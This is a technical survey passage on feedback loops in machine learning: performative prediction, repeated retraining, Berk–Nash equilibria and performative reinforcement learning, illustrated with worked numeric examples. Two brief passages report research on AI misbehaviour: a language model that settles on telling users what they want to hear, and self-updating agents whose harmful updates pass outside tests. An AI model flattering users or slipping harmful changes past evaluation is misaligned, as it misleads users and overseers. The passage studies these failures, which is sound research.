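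This limit is too large to be useful. In the fitness example it is 16, although *L* can never exceed 2.69 and the actual shortfall is 0.29. In the paper's first simulation, with six machine actions, 30 steps and γ = 2, the limit exceeds 10⁴⁷. The score there can only lie between 0 and about 102 (up to 54 from entropy and 48 from reward), so any policy would satisfy the limit.

The proof also contains a mistake in the line that limits the shortfall to a multiple of the square of the summed model errors, weighted by reward. In the fitness example, the errors of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel, so the line as written implies that the shortfall is zero. The same line also multiplies by a constant that measures how sharply *L* curves, whereas the standard inequality divides by it.

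A much smaller limit follows directly from the definition of a fixed point. Call the final policy *Q*∞ and its human model *P*∞, and compare *Q*∞ with the best policy that does not react to what the person does, which is the only kind AREA chooses in this case. *Q*∞ scores at least as well as that policy against *P*∞. Its predicted score is also its real score, because the reward is a matched feature and the entropy does not depend on people. Therefore

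shortfall ≤ γ × (real reward of the best policy − reward that *P*∞ predicts for it).

In the fitness example, this gives 2 × (0.77 − 0.50), or about 0.53. In the simulation, where rewards range from 0 to 24, the limit is at most 48. That is still nearly half the range of *L*, but an engineer who knew more about the model's errors could lower the limit. The final policy can be far from the best only if its model badly underestimates the best policy, which can happen even when the model matches the final policy's average reward.

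Ross and Bagnell also prove an upper bound on a policy's shortfall, based on its model's errors. They measure the error separately for each situation and action before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. By this measure, the fitness app's final model is off by 40 percentage points for each prompt, although its overall average is exactly right. For a model fitted to a single batch of data, the bound also grows with how much more often the compared policies take any given action than it appears in the data. This is because a small average error can hide a large error about an action that is rare in the data. They prove that this bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the policy's shortfall is as large as the bound allows.

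### Fixed points with a model that is too simple

Economists call a situation like the fitness app's a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study decision-makers who don't consider the true model possible. In equilibrium, each decision-maker's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs are the best fit, among the models they consider possible, to the data that the strategies produce. The best fit is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with the model instead of the truth.

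AREA's fixed points closely resemble these equilibria. For a given policy, maximising causal entropy with matched features gives the best fit in AREA's family, as measured by expected log loss. The main difference is that AREA's policy maximises entropy as well as reward.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, unlike a self-confirming one, a decision-maker's beliefs can be wrong even about actions they take all the time. The fitness app's model is wrong in this way. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A student's performances vary at random around the same average, so a bad one usually precedes a better one and a good one usually precedes a worse one. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and ends up criticising some above-average work. Another of their examples is Sargent's government, with its Phillips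 curve.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study has at least one such equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. They do not prove that behaviour always converges, and one of their examples shows how an alternating scheme can fail to converge. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that demand is *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values are *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which are outside both ranges.

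If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting model is 40 − 3 × price. This model correctly predicts revenue of 68 at a price of 2, but it predicts 100 at a price of 10, so the seller switches to 10. Revenue at 10 is actually 20. Every model that fits the new data predicts that 2 would earn more, so the seller switches back. A seller who refits to only the latest data would alternate between the two prices forever.

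The only equilibrium is for the seller to charge 2 in 35 of every 36 periods, at random. The best-fitting model then predicts the same revenue from both prices. AREA's softmax rule would hardly help with γ = 2, because the predicted revenues differ by more than 30 at each switch and the rule would almost always choose the price with the higher predicted revenue. A constraint like the one in Theorem 7 would not help either, because the seller expects 100 from the high price and gets 20, so no model could both match the data and keep the predicted score from falling.

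Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, extend the idea to sequential decisions in a changing situation. They prove that a fixed point exists if, among other conditions, there are finitely many situations and actions, every policy eventually leads to every situation, and no candidate model assigns zero probability to an event that can occur. They also add entropy to the decision-maker's objective, as AREA does, and show that each model then has a unique best policy, which changes continuously with the model. This prevents sudden jumps in the policy step but does not by itself make alternation converge.

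Their learning algorithm, which does not alternate, tries out candidate models, runs the policy each one recommends, and comes to favour the model that predicts best under its own policy. That model may not be a fixed point, because another model might fit the data from the same policy better. In the navigation example, the model has a single rate at which drivers follow recommendations. AREA settles at 64%, but a rate of about 66% has the smallest error under its own policy.

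Zhu and Han tested the algorithm with four candidate models, each made by mixing the true rule with a different amount of random noise. The algorithm chose the least noisy model in about 82% of rounds. But that model is the most accurate under any policy, so the test does not cover the problem the fitness app and the seller face, where the policy determines which model looks best.

Even when a learner may never settle on one action, an analyst can work out which actions it could keep taking. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a later method by Esponda and Pouzo. The analyst starts with all possible actions and repeatedly deletes those that are not optimal under any model that best fits data from the remaining actions. When nothing more can be deleted, the analyst is left with every action the learner could take indefinitely, including as part of a cycle. For the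 seller, both prices remain. Xu and colleagues apply the method to a language model that cannot distinguish users' approval from accuracy. They prove that, depending on the rewards, it can settle on telling users what they want to hear or keep switching between behaviours.

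## Repeated retraining of predictive models, 2020 to 2026

The convergence theorems for AREA assume that people respond to the machine by the same rule in every round. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in their theory of performative prediction. After a company deploys a model, the theory allows people to change what they do, and even the traits that the company records about them, in any way, provided only that the same model always produces the same data.

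Repeated retraining merges the two steps of an alternating scheme, in which the model and the policy are updated in turn. A bank that predicts each applicant's risk of default usually has a fixed rule for acting on the prediction, such as charging more interest when the risk is higher, so updating the model also updates the policy. Each round consists of deploying the model, collecting new data and refitting. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways the bank's model can change those data. Higher interest makes default more likely, which the bank could allow for by including the interest rate in the model. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to look like safe borrowers, which is harder to correct because it breaks the patterns the model learned.

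### Stable and optimal models in symbols

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. Let *z* be one record, such as an applicant's finances and whether they repaid, and let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's error, or loss, on that record. The distribution map *D* gives the distribution of records, *D*(θ), that appears after the bank deploys θ. One round of retraining is then

θₜ₊₁ = *G*(θₜ) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* from *D*(θₜ).

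The two kinds of solution differ in a single symbol:

- θₛ is performatively stable if it is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* from *D*(θₛ).
- θₒ is performatively optimal if it is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* from *D*(θ).

The search for a stable model tries different values of θ on fixed data, while the search for an optimal one also accounts for how the data change with θ. In game theory, a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal one to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side moves first and anticipates the other's reaction.

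Neither definition includes the interests of the people in the data. The loss measures how well the model meets the bank's own standard, which is usually predictive accuracy.

To prove that retraining converges, Perdomo and colleagues need a limit on how strongly the model influences the data. They call the map ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

*W*₁(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. *W*₁ is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the paper's simulation of credit scoring, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines by ε times the weight the model gives each feature. Doubling a weight therefore doubles the manipulation of that feature, which does not affect whether the applicant repays.

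### Why retraining converges when the influence is weak

The main theorem uses two properties of the loss, and its letters β and γ have these meanings only here. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters move, so that at a distance *r* from the minimum the slope is at least γ*r*. The theorem states that

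‖*G*(θ) − *G*(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take two deployed models, θ and θ′. By the definition of sensitivity, their data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any candidate model differs between the two datasets by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. *G*(θ′) has the lowest loss on the second dataset, so its slope there is zero (leaving aside minima at the edge of the allowed range). Its slope on the first dataset is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
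4. By strong convexity, that slope is also at least γ times the distance from *G*(θ′) to *G*(θ), the minimum for the first dataset. Dividing by γ gives the theorem.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point. Convergence is faster when the ratio is smaller. Reducing the distance from the stable model to less than a hundredth of its initial value takes seven rounds with a ratio of 0.5 and 459 rounds with a ratio of 0.99.

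For the assistant that people come to rely on, the loss is the squared gap between help and need. This makes β and γ equal, so the condition reduces to ε < 1, where ε is the absolute value of the reliance coefficient. This agrees with the earlier table, where help settled with a coefficient of 0.5 but not with −1, 1 or 1.5.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs each of its assumptions. Suppose a prediction can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the loss is the prediction multiplied by the outcome, and the outcome is one hundredth of the last prediction. This loss is linear in the prediction, so it has no curvature. When the outcome is positive, the best prediction is −1. That makes the next outcome negative, so the best prediction becomes 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly predictions influence outcomes.

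Retraining can still converge above the threshold. With a reliance coefficient of 1.5 and both help and need capped at 1, retraining that starts from no help reaches the fixed point at maximum help in four rounds.

In practice, a bank has only a limited number of records per round, not the whole distribution. The paper's guarantee then allows only half as much sensitivity and requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of features in each.

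The theorem also assumes that the bank learns everyone's outcome, but banks see repayments only from people they lend to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that these missing outcomes can make the theorem's result fail even if applicants never react to the model. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, and one in ten has a certain trait. The model has a single non-negative weight for this trait. With a weight of zero, the bank lends to everyone, and with a positive weight, it lends only to people with the trait.

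If the bank could see all outcomes, retraining would set the weight to zero in one round. But a bank that starts with a positive weight sees outcomes only for people with the trait, all of whom repay, so it raises the weight to the maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for these people and a 5% chance for everyone else. The bank then turns away 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay, and its data contain no evidence of the mistake.

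Valdrighi and colleagues address the problem by fitting the model to the worst case within a range of plausible repayment rates for rejected applicants. This keeps each refitted model within a known distance of the model that complete data would give, but the distance is small only if the bank already knows a good deal about the people it rejects.

### Retraining that converges to the worst model

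Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too large to rule out any model, and gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

Their algebra fits a shop that decides how heavily to promote a product, on a scale from 0 to 1. Promotion at level θ costs θ²/2 and earns θ times the demand. Demand is 0.75θ, because promotion makes people want the product. Each month the shop measures demand, assumes it is fixed, and sets θ equal to it to maximize profit.

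| Round | Promotion | Demand | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio εβ/γ is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. Retraining leads to no promotion and no profit, the worst result on the scale, while full promotion would earn 0.25 every month. At that stable point, the shop sees no demand, so it has no reason to promote.

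In this example, a ratio below one half would make zero the best level as well as the stable one. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that below the same threshold, and under a further condition on how the data change between models, the real cost has a single valley, so a search that measures the real cost of each deployed model cannot get stuck at a poor model. They also propose estimating the distribution map first and then optimising against the estimate. The shop could try two levels of promotion, find that demand is three quarters of promotion, and choose the maximum level. This method is efficient when the map has a simple form, for example when the data shift in proportion to the parameters.

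Even an optimal model is optimal only under the chosen loss function. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses predicted survival to decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates blood outside the body. Patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10% do not get it. If the model predicts less than 10% for people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen because they no longer receive the treatment. ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save them, but the hospital would not find out. Retraining would confirm the low predictions, and a loss function that counts only prediction errors would not measure this harm.

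### When no single model is stable

Cutoffs like the hospital's cause a further problem, because a tiny change in a prediction can completely change a person's treatment. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin, where schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

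An extreme version of the school example matches a counterexample from 2020. Suppose all students are alike, and the school helps them if it predicts a graduation rate of one half or less. All of them graduate with help and none graduate without it. If the school predicts 0, everyone graduates, so the refitted model predicts 1. The school then helps nobody, nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No prediction is stable, because any prediction up to one half produces a rate of 1 and any higher prediction produces a rate of 0.

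If the map has no such jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions, such as a convex loss and bounded parameters, but finding it can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by even a small amount.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. One example is finding a dead end in a maze of one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. A walker who starts in a room with no way in can never return to an earlier room, so the walk must end in a room with no way out. But the maze may have exponentially many rooms, and no known shortcut works for every maze. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Finding a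 Nash equilibrium in a general game is one of the hardest problems in the class, and finding a stable model is equally hard.

The proof uses a simple kind of retraining in which the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z* and the data are *z* = *g*(θ), so refitting turns θ into *g*(θ). A stable model is then a fixed point of *g*, and *g* can be almost any function. Anagnostides and colleagues keep the influence close to the threshold by mixing a difficult function *T* with a large share of the current model, as in *g*(θ) = 0.99θ + 0.01*T*(θ). This has the same fixed points as *T*, and if *T* at most doubles distances, *g* stretches them by at most 1%. However, the search has to be 100 times as precise, so close to the threshold the problem is hard only when high precision is required.

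The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, the stable point of a linear map can be found by solving ordinary linear equations. The problem becomes hard when each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1, because finding the stable point then also means finding which parameters end up at a limit.

Nobody has proved that fast algorithms for PPAD-hard problems are impossible, so Anagnostides and colleagues add a result that does not depend on this question. If the only way to learn about the map is to deploy a model and see what refitting gives, then in the worst case the number of deployments needed by retraining or any other method can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

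### Mixing the models from many rounds

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. In their scheme, the school keeps the models from many rounds and draws one at random for each student. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produces. A stable mixture can exist even when no single model is stable.

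Their theorem concerns learners that keep their *regret* low. Regret compares a learner's total loss over *T* rounds with that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret = ∑ₜ ℓ(*z*ₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of ∑ₜ ℓ(*z*ₜ; θ).

A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data it meets. For a strongly convex loss, refitting to all past data is such a learner, but refitting to only the latest data is not. In the school example, with a first prediction of 0, the two methods give:

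| Round | Prediction, fitted to the latest data | Prediction, fitted to all past data | Share who graduate under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Later | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | approaches 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

With hindsight, the best fixed prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 in every round. The first method has an error of 1 in every round, so its regret stays at 0.75 per round. The second method's regret is about 0.003 per round after 1,000 rounds.

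The theorem states that if the school draws at random from the models of all *T* rounds, with equal chances, the mixture is stable up to an error of Regret/*T*. The proof takes any rival model θ\* and asks how much better it would do than the mixture on the mixture's own data:

average over *t* of E[ℓ(*z*; θₜ) − ℓ(*z*; θ\*)], with *z* from *D*(θₜ).

The learner chose θₜ before receiving *z*ₜ, and *z*ₜ was a fresh draw from *D*(θₜ), so the expected difference in each round equals, on average, the difference on the record the learner received. The sum of these observed differences over all rounds cannot exceed the regret, because regret compares the learner with the best rival. Dividing by *T* gives the theorem.

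This argument doesn't depend on any property of the distribution map, because a no-regret guarantee already holds against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and people who react to a model are no worse than such an opponent. The theorem extends Perdomo's 2025 result on accurate prediction to cases where predictions also change people's recorded traits. It also covers several companies at once, whereas earlier results for several companies required their combined influence to be weak. For example, if rival navigation apps all send drivers through the same streets, and each app uses a no-regret learner, the joint record of their models is stable for each app.

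The students gain nothing from this stability. In the table, the predictions settle near one half under the second method, but the school still helps everyone in one year and nobody in the next. Under the random mixture, the school helps about half the students each year. If it always predicted 0, it would help everyone and everyone would graduate, although its predictions would have the largest possible error.

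The same proof works if the data depend on every model deployed so far, so it covers lasting adaptation. But the guarantee treats the resulting data as fixed, which makes it weaker than it may seem. Suppose an assistant's help makes people a little more dependent each year. A no-regret learner predicts their need almost as well as the best fixed prediction for those years, but the guarantee doesn't cover how much help they would have needed with a different assistant.

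### Fewer deployments

A no-regret learner may need thousands of rounds, each requiring a deployment. A large platform may release only a few dozen models a year, even if it collects hundreds of thousands of records a day. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore try to find a stable mixture with as few deployments as possible.

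The method discards alternative models in large groups. After deploying a model, the company measures the slope of the average loss on the data that this model produced. If the loss is convex, no model on the uphill side can fit those data better, so the program discards that side and picks the next model to deploy from the rest. Once the program has discarded almost all the models, for every alternative there is at least one deployed model that fits the data it produced at least as well as the alternative does. The program then calculates how often to use each deployed model so that no alternative outperforms the mixture by more than a small margin.

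For the school's single number, this method repeatedly halves the range of possible predictions. The school deploys 0.5 and everyone graduates, which rules out all lower predictions as rivals. It then deploys 0.75 and nobody graduates, which rules out all higher ones. Next it tries 0.625, then 0.5625, and so on. After ten deployments, an equal mixture of the first and last models is stable to within about 0.0005. Refitting to all past data takes more than 7,000 rounds to reach the same stability.

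In general, the number of deployments is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. Making the mixture ten times as accurate adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas a no-regret learner would need at least about ten times as many. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when the required accuracy is high. The method suits a credit score with twenty factors, but a network with millions of parameters would need far too many deployments. Such networks also rarely have a convex loss, and without one, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist.

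If εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can also turn the mixture back into one model by averaging the parameters. Unlike retraining, this method does not slow down when εβ/γ is near 1. Above 1, the average may not be stable. In the school example, the average is close to 0.5, and no prediction is stable.

### A part of the outcome that the model does not influence

Hardt makes a different assumption, under which a single model can settle even when its influence is strong. The outcome must contain a part that does not depend on the model, which Hardt calls the *stable signal*. If this part is *s*, and β is once again the strength of the model's influence, then

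average outcome = *s* + β × prediction.

In each round, the company minimises the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Penalties like this are called *regularisation*, and their usual purpose is to stop a model from fitting chance patterns. In this case, the penalty shrinks each new prediction and so weakens the feedback:

new prediction = (*s* + β × old prediction)/(1 + δ).

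This converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and its limit is *s*/(1 + δ − β). A large enough penalty therefore makes it converge however strong the influence is.

In the reliance example, *s* is the need of 0.2 that people would have with no assistant. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, help grew without limit. With a penalty of 1, it goes through 0, 0.1, 0.175 and 0.231 and converges to 0.4. Other penalties lead to other levels:

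| Penalty δ | Help in the long run | Measured need in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.024 | 0.235 |

At each of these limits, the assistant supplies only part of the need it measures: half with a penalty of 1, a quarter with 3 and a tenth with 9. The rehabilitation robot was similarly designed to give slightly less help than the patient seemed to need. The mathematics guarantees convergence in all three cases but doesn't show which penalty is preferable. With a penalty of 1, people need four times as much help as they would have without the assistant, and half of that need goes unmet.

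The penalty preserves the *direction* of the stable signal, meaning the proportions between predictions for different cases. Suppose two videos have qualities of 1 and 2. The site displays videos more prominently when it predicts more watch time, so watch time is a tenth of the quality plus 1.5 times the prediction. The site starts with the wrong order, predicting 2 for the worse video and 1 for the better one. With a penalty of 1, the better video's prediction overtakes the other's in the seventh round, and the predictions settle at 0.2 and 0.4, which rank the videos correctly although their sizes are wrong.

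The ranking can be wrong if promotion raises watch time more for some videos than for others. Suppose it raises the worse video's watch time by 1.8 times the prediction, perhaps because of a catchier title, and the better video's by 1.0 times. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 0.5 for the worse video and 0.2 for the better one. The stable signal that retraining finds may not be a good one either, since it includes any appeal that comes from a misleading title and is unaffected by the site's predictions.

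Hardt applies the same idea to language models that a company trains partly on text from earlier models. The stable signal is fresh text by people. If 10% of the training text in every round is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance from human text halves in seven rounds. If the company instead trains on a growing pool of text from every round so far, each halving eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping all past data preserves early errors here, although it steadied the school's predictions. The calculation assumes that earlier models don't affect the fresh text, which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno give reason to doubt.

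### Recovering the undisturbed need from three rounds

If the outcome has this form, the company does not have to wait for retraining to converge. Each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so the company can calculate β from three successive predictions. In the first reliance example, which had no penalty, help of 0, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is β. The company can then find the undisturbed need by subtracting the effect of past help from any new measurement, for example 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

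The method does not require a round without help. An assistant that starts at 1 moves to 0.7 and then 0.55. The ratio of the changes is again 0.5, and 0.7 − 0.5 × 1 gives 0.2, a level of need that nobody in the data showed. The method also works when retraining diverges. With β = 1.5, the values 0, 0.2 and 0.5 give a ratio of 1.5, so the company could see the divergence after two updates. A company that cares about people's independence could use these numbers, but ordinary retraining does not involve calculating them.

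The calculation fails at a fixed point, where both changes are zero and their ratio is undefined. Near a fixed point, the changes may be smaller than the random error in the measurements. Hardt's formula does not allow for this error because it assumes unlimited data in every round. It also relies on the straight-line relationship between help and need. If need levels off at high levels of help, the result from the three rounds applies only to the range they cover.

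It also fails if people or their circumstances change between rounds. Suppose β is 0.5 throughout, but the undisturbed need rises from 0.2 to 0.25 between the first and second measurements because of an illness unrelated to the assistant. Help then goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.35. Using the ratio, we would estimate that β is 0.75 and that help will settle at 0.8, but it will actually settle at 0.5. Lasting adaptation can cause a similar error. If people rely more heavily on each unit of help the longer they use the assistant, β changes from round to round, and the ratio of two changes no longer measures it.

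## Policies that change their own environment, 2022 to 2026

The retraining theorems for predictive models apply to systems that make one decision about each person. A tutoring program or a household robot takes many actions in a row, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) extended the theory to such systems in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

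In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a machine looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time. The theory describes the machine's environment by a reward for each action in each situation, or *state*, and by transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state to another. These rewards and probabilities stay the same when the machine adopts a new policy, but in *performative* reinforcement learning both can depend on the deployed policy.

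Mandal and colleagues name cooperation between people and AI as a canonical example. When a person and a robot carry a table together, both of them affect where the table goes next. If the person gets used to the robot and starts to push differently, the same robot action has different results, so the transition probabilities in the robot's environment have changed. The way the person responds is part of that environment and can change with every policy.

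### A good policy that retraining abandons

The theory needs a way to score one policy in the environment that another policy produces. The value of following π in the environment that π′ produces is

*V*(π, π′) = E[∑ₖ γᵏ *r*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ; π′)],

where *s*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the state and action at step *k*, and *r* is the reward. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. In this notation, a performatively stable policy π maximises *V*(·, π), where the environment stays fixed, and a performatively optimal one maximises *V*(π, π), where the environment changes with the policy.

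Mandal and colleagues show how these differ with a single state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the machine chooses *a* with probability θ, then *a* earns ½ − εθ and *b* earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a positive number below ¼. An app might face such rewards if *a* is a free tip and *b* is a paid offer, and frequent tips make people more receptive to offers but tired of tips. The average reward per step is

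θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ).

This is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8. A machine that always plays *b* earns only ½. But that policy is stable, because *a* also earns ½ in the environment it produces.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the machine starts with the optimal policy, which earns 0.525. Its records show that *b* earns 0.55 and *a* earns 0.45. Retraining treats these rewards as fixed, so the machine switches to playing *b* every time, with a predicted reward of 0.55. It earns 0.5, because the offers worked because of the tips. The same thing happens from any other starting point, since *b* looks better whenever the machine plays *a* at all.

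*When Better Gets Worse* (2026) describes the same failure in AI agents that update themselves. A harmful update can pass even a reliable outside test if deploying it will change the environment used for the test.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Retraining may also fail to settle. The total reward is linear in how often the machine takes each action, and the earlier example with a linear loss alternated forever. Mandal and colleagues therefore add a penalty that gives the problem some curvature. Let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the machine takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times discounted. In each round, the program chooses *d* to maximise

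∑ *d*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/2) ∑ *d*(*s*, *a*)²,

considering only values of *d* that some policy could produce under the current transition probabilities. The penalty is smallest when the machine spreads its visits evenly over states and actions, so a larger λ makes the policy more random.

The theorem states that retraining converges to a policy that is stable for this penalised objective if

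λ > 12*S*√*S*(2εᵣ + 5*S*εₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Here *S* is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how sensitive the rewards and the transition probabilities are to changes in *d*. The contraction argument for predictors does not apply directly, because new transition probabilities also change which values of *d* are possible. The proof uses an equivalent problem that avoids this difficulty.

The condition is very demanding. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of only 0.01 and fixed transition probabilities, the penalty λ must exceed about 76,000. Suppose the machine visits all ten states equally often, and one of two actions earns one point more than the other with the same later consequences. A penalty this large would make the machine choose the better action 50.0007% of the time.

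A moderate penalty can help, as the tips and offers show. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, each round of penalised retraining changes the share of tips from θ to ½ − 0.02θ/λ, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. An app that starts with offers only ends up as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of tips in the long run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | alternates between 0% and 50% | 0.500 |
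| 0.04 | 33% | 0.522 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.508 |
| 76,000 | 50% | 0.500 |

The gain at 0.04 is partly luck, because the penalty pushes every policy towards randomness and the best policy in this example happens to be a mixture.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how much less the final policy earns than the optimal one. For the case with 10 states and two actions in each, the bound is about 126,000 times an unspecified constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10.

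### Smaller penalties and larger environments

The figure of 76,000 comes more from the method of proof than from the problem. The theorem for predictors does apply if the transition probabilities are fixed. The penalised objective has smoothness 1 and strong convexity λ, so the ratio 0.01/λ must stay below 1, and any λ above 0.01 is enough.

Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, proved that a weaker condition is sufficient, even when the transition probabilities change. In the same example, it requires a λ of about 0.03, so the machine would randomise only between actions whose rewards are within about 0.03 of each other. If the transition probabilities respond too strongly, the theorem does not apply, however large the penalty.

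Their result was designed for environments with very many states, such as all the possible histories of a user on a news site. It assumes that a limited list of known features determines every action's reward and transition probabilities, so the amount of data required depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

When the machine learns from records, both papers must also assume that the deployed policy already provides data on whatever the best policy for the current environment would do. The simulated robot car that never merged violated this assumption because its records contained no merges.

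### Two agents on a grid

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated grid where two agents share control of one moving figure. The first agent, which retrains, chooses a direction, and the second can override it for a penalty of 0.05. An ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.01, and a step onto a hazard carries a penalty of 0.5. The second agent plans with a slightly different map, so the two may disagree about the route. It chooses by a softmax rule, where β sets how sharply it reacts to differences in value.

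With a penalty weight of 1, retraining settled on a stable policy if the second agent reacted smoothly, but not if β was 200. With β at 10, it settled only if the penalty was large enough, and larger penalties sped it up. When the first agent learned from a limited number of recorded runs, its policy ended up near the stable one, and more runs brought it closer.

The experiments show that retraining can converge with far smaller penalties than the 2023 theorem requires. They provide little evidence about people, because the second agent followed a formula and had fully responded by the next round.

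### People who adjust gradually

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the environment responds immediately to the policy. In their version, the environment in each round depends on the current policy and the previous round's environment.

Suppose that people come to rely on an assistant, and that their measured need for help closes only half the gap to its long-run level in each round. That level is 0.2 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the amount of help. If the assistant raises its help from 0 to 0.4 and keeps it there, need rises from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375 on its way to 0.4. An engineer who retrains after one round would underestimate the effect of the help by half.

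One remedy is to deploy the same policy for several rounds and retrain only on data from the last round. This wastes the earlier data, so Rank and colleagues propose *mixed delayed repeated retraining*, which uses data from every round but takes more from recent ones. In their main experiments, they kept the policy in place for three rounds and took 1.1 times as much data from each round as from the one before, so about 37% came from the last. In their theoretical analysis, the saving in data per round is largest when the environment changes slowly, because older records are then still nearly correct.

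They tested this on a similar grid, with a second agent that moved either 50% or 15% of the way towards its new response in each round. The mixed method settled after the fewest deployments in both cases. The researchers measured how close each method was to the average of its own last ten policies, which shows how quickly it settled but not how much reward its final policy earned.

The theory still assumes that if a policy stays in place, the environment approaches a state that does not depend on where it started. This fits an attention span that recovers after a dull week, but not a child who has learned to read with a tutoring program, because the child will still be able to read if the program returns to its first policy.

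### Why mixing policies is not enough

Farina and Perdomo showed that, for predictors, a mixture of models can be stable no matter how people respond. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this fails when a machine takes a sequence of actions and its policy changes the environment's transition probabilities.

In a small version of the counterexample, the machine goes left or right at each of two steps. The same side is safe at both steps, and the other side ends the attempt. The machine earns a reward only if it gets through both steps. The environment responds to each policy by setting the safe side to whichever one gives that policy the lower chance of success.

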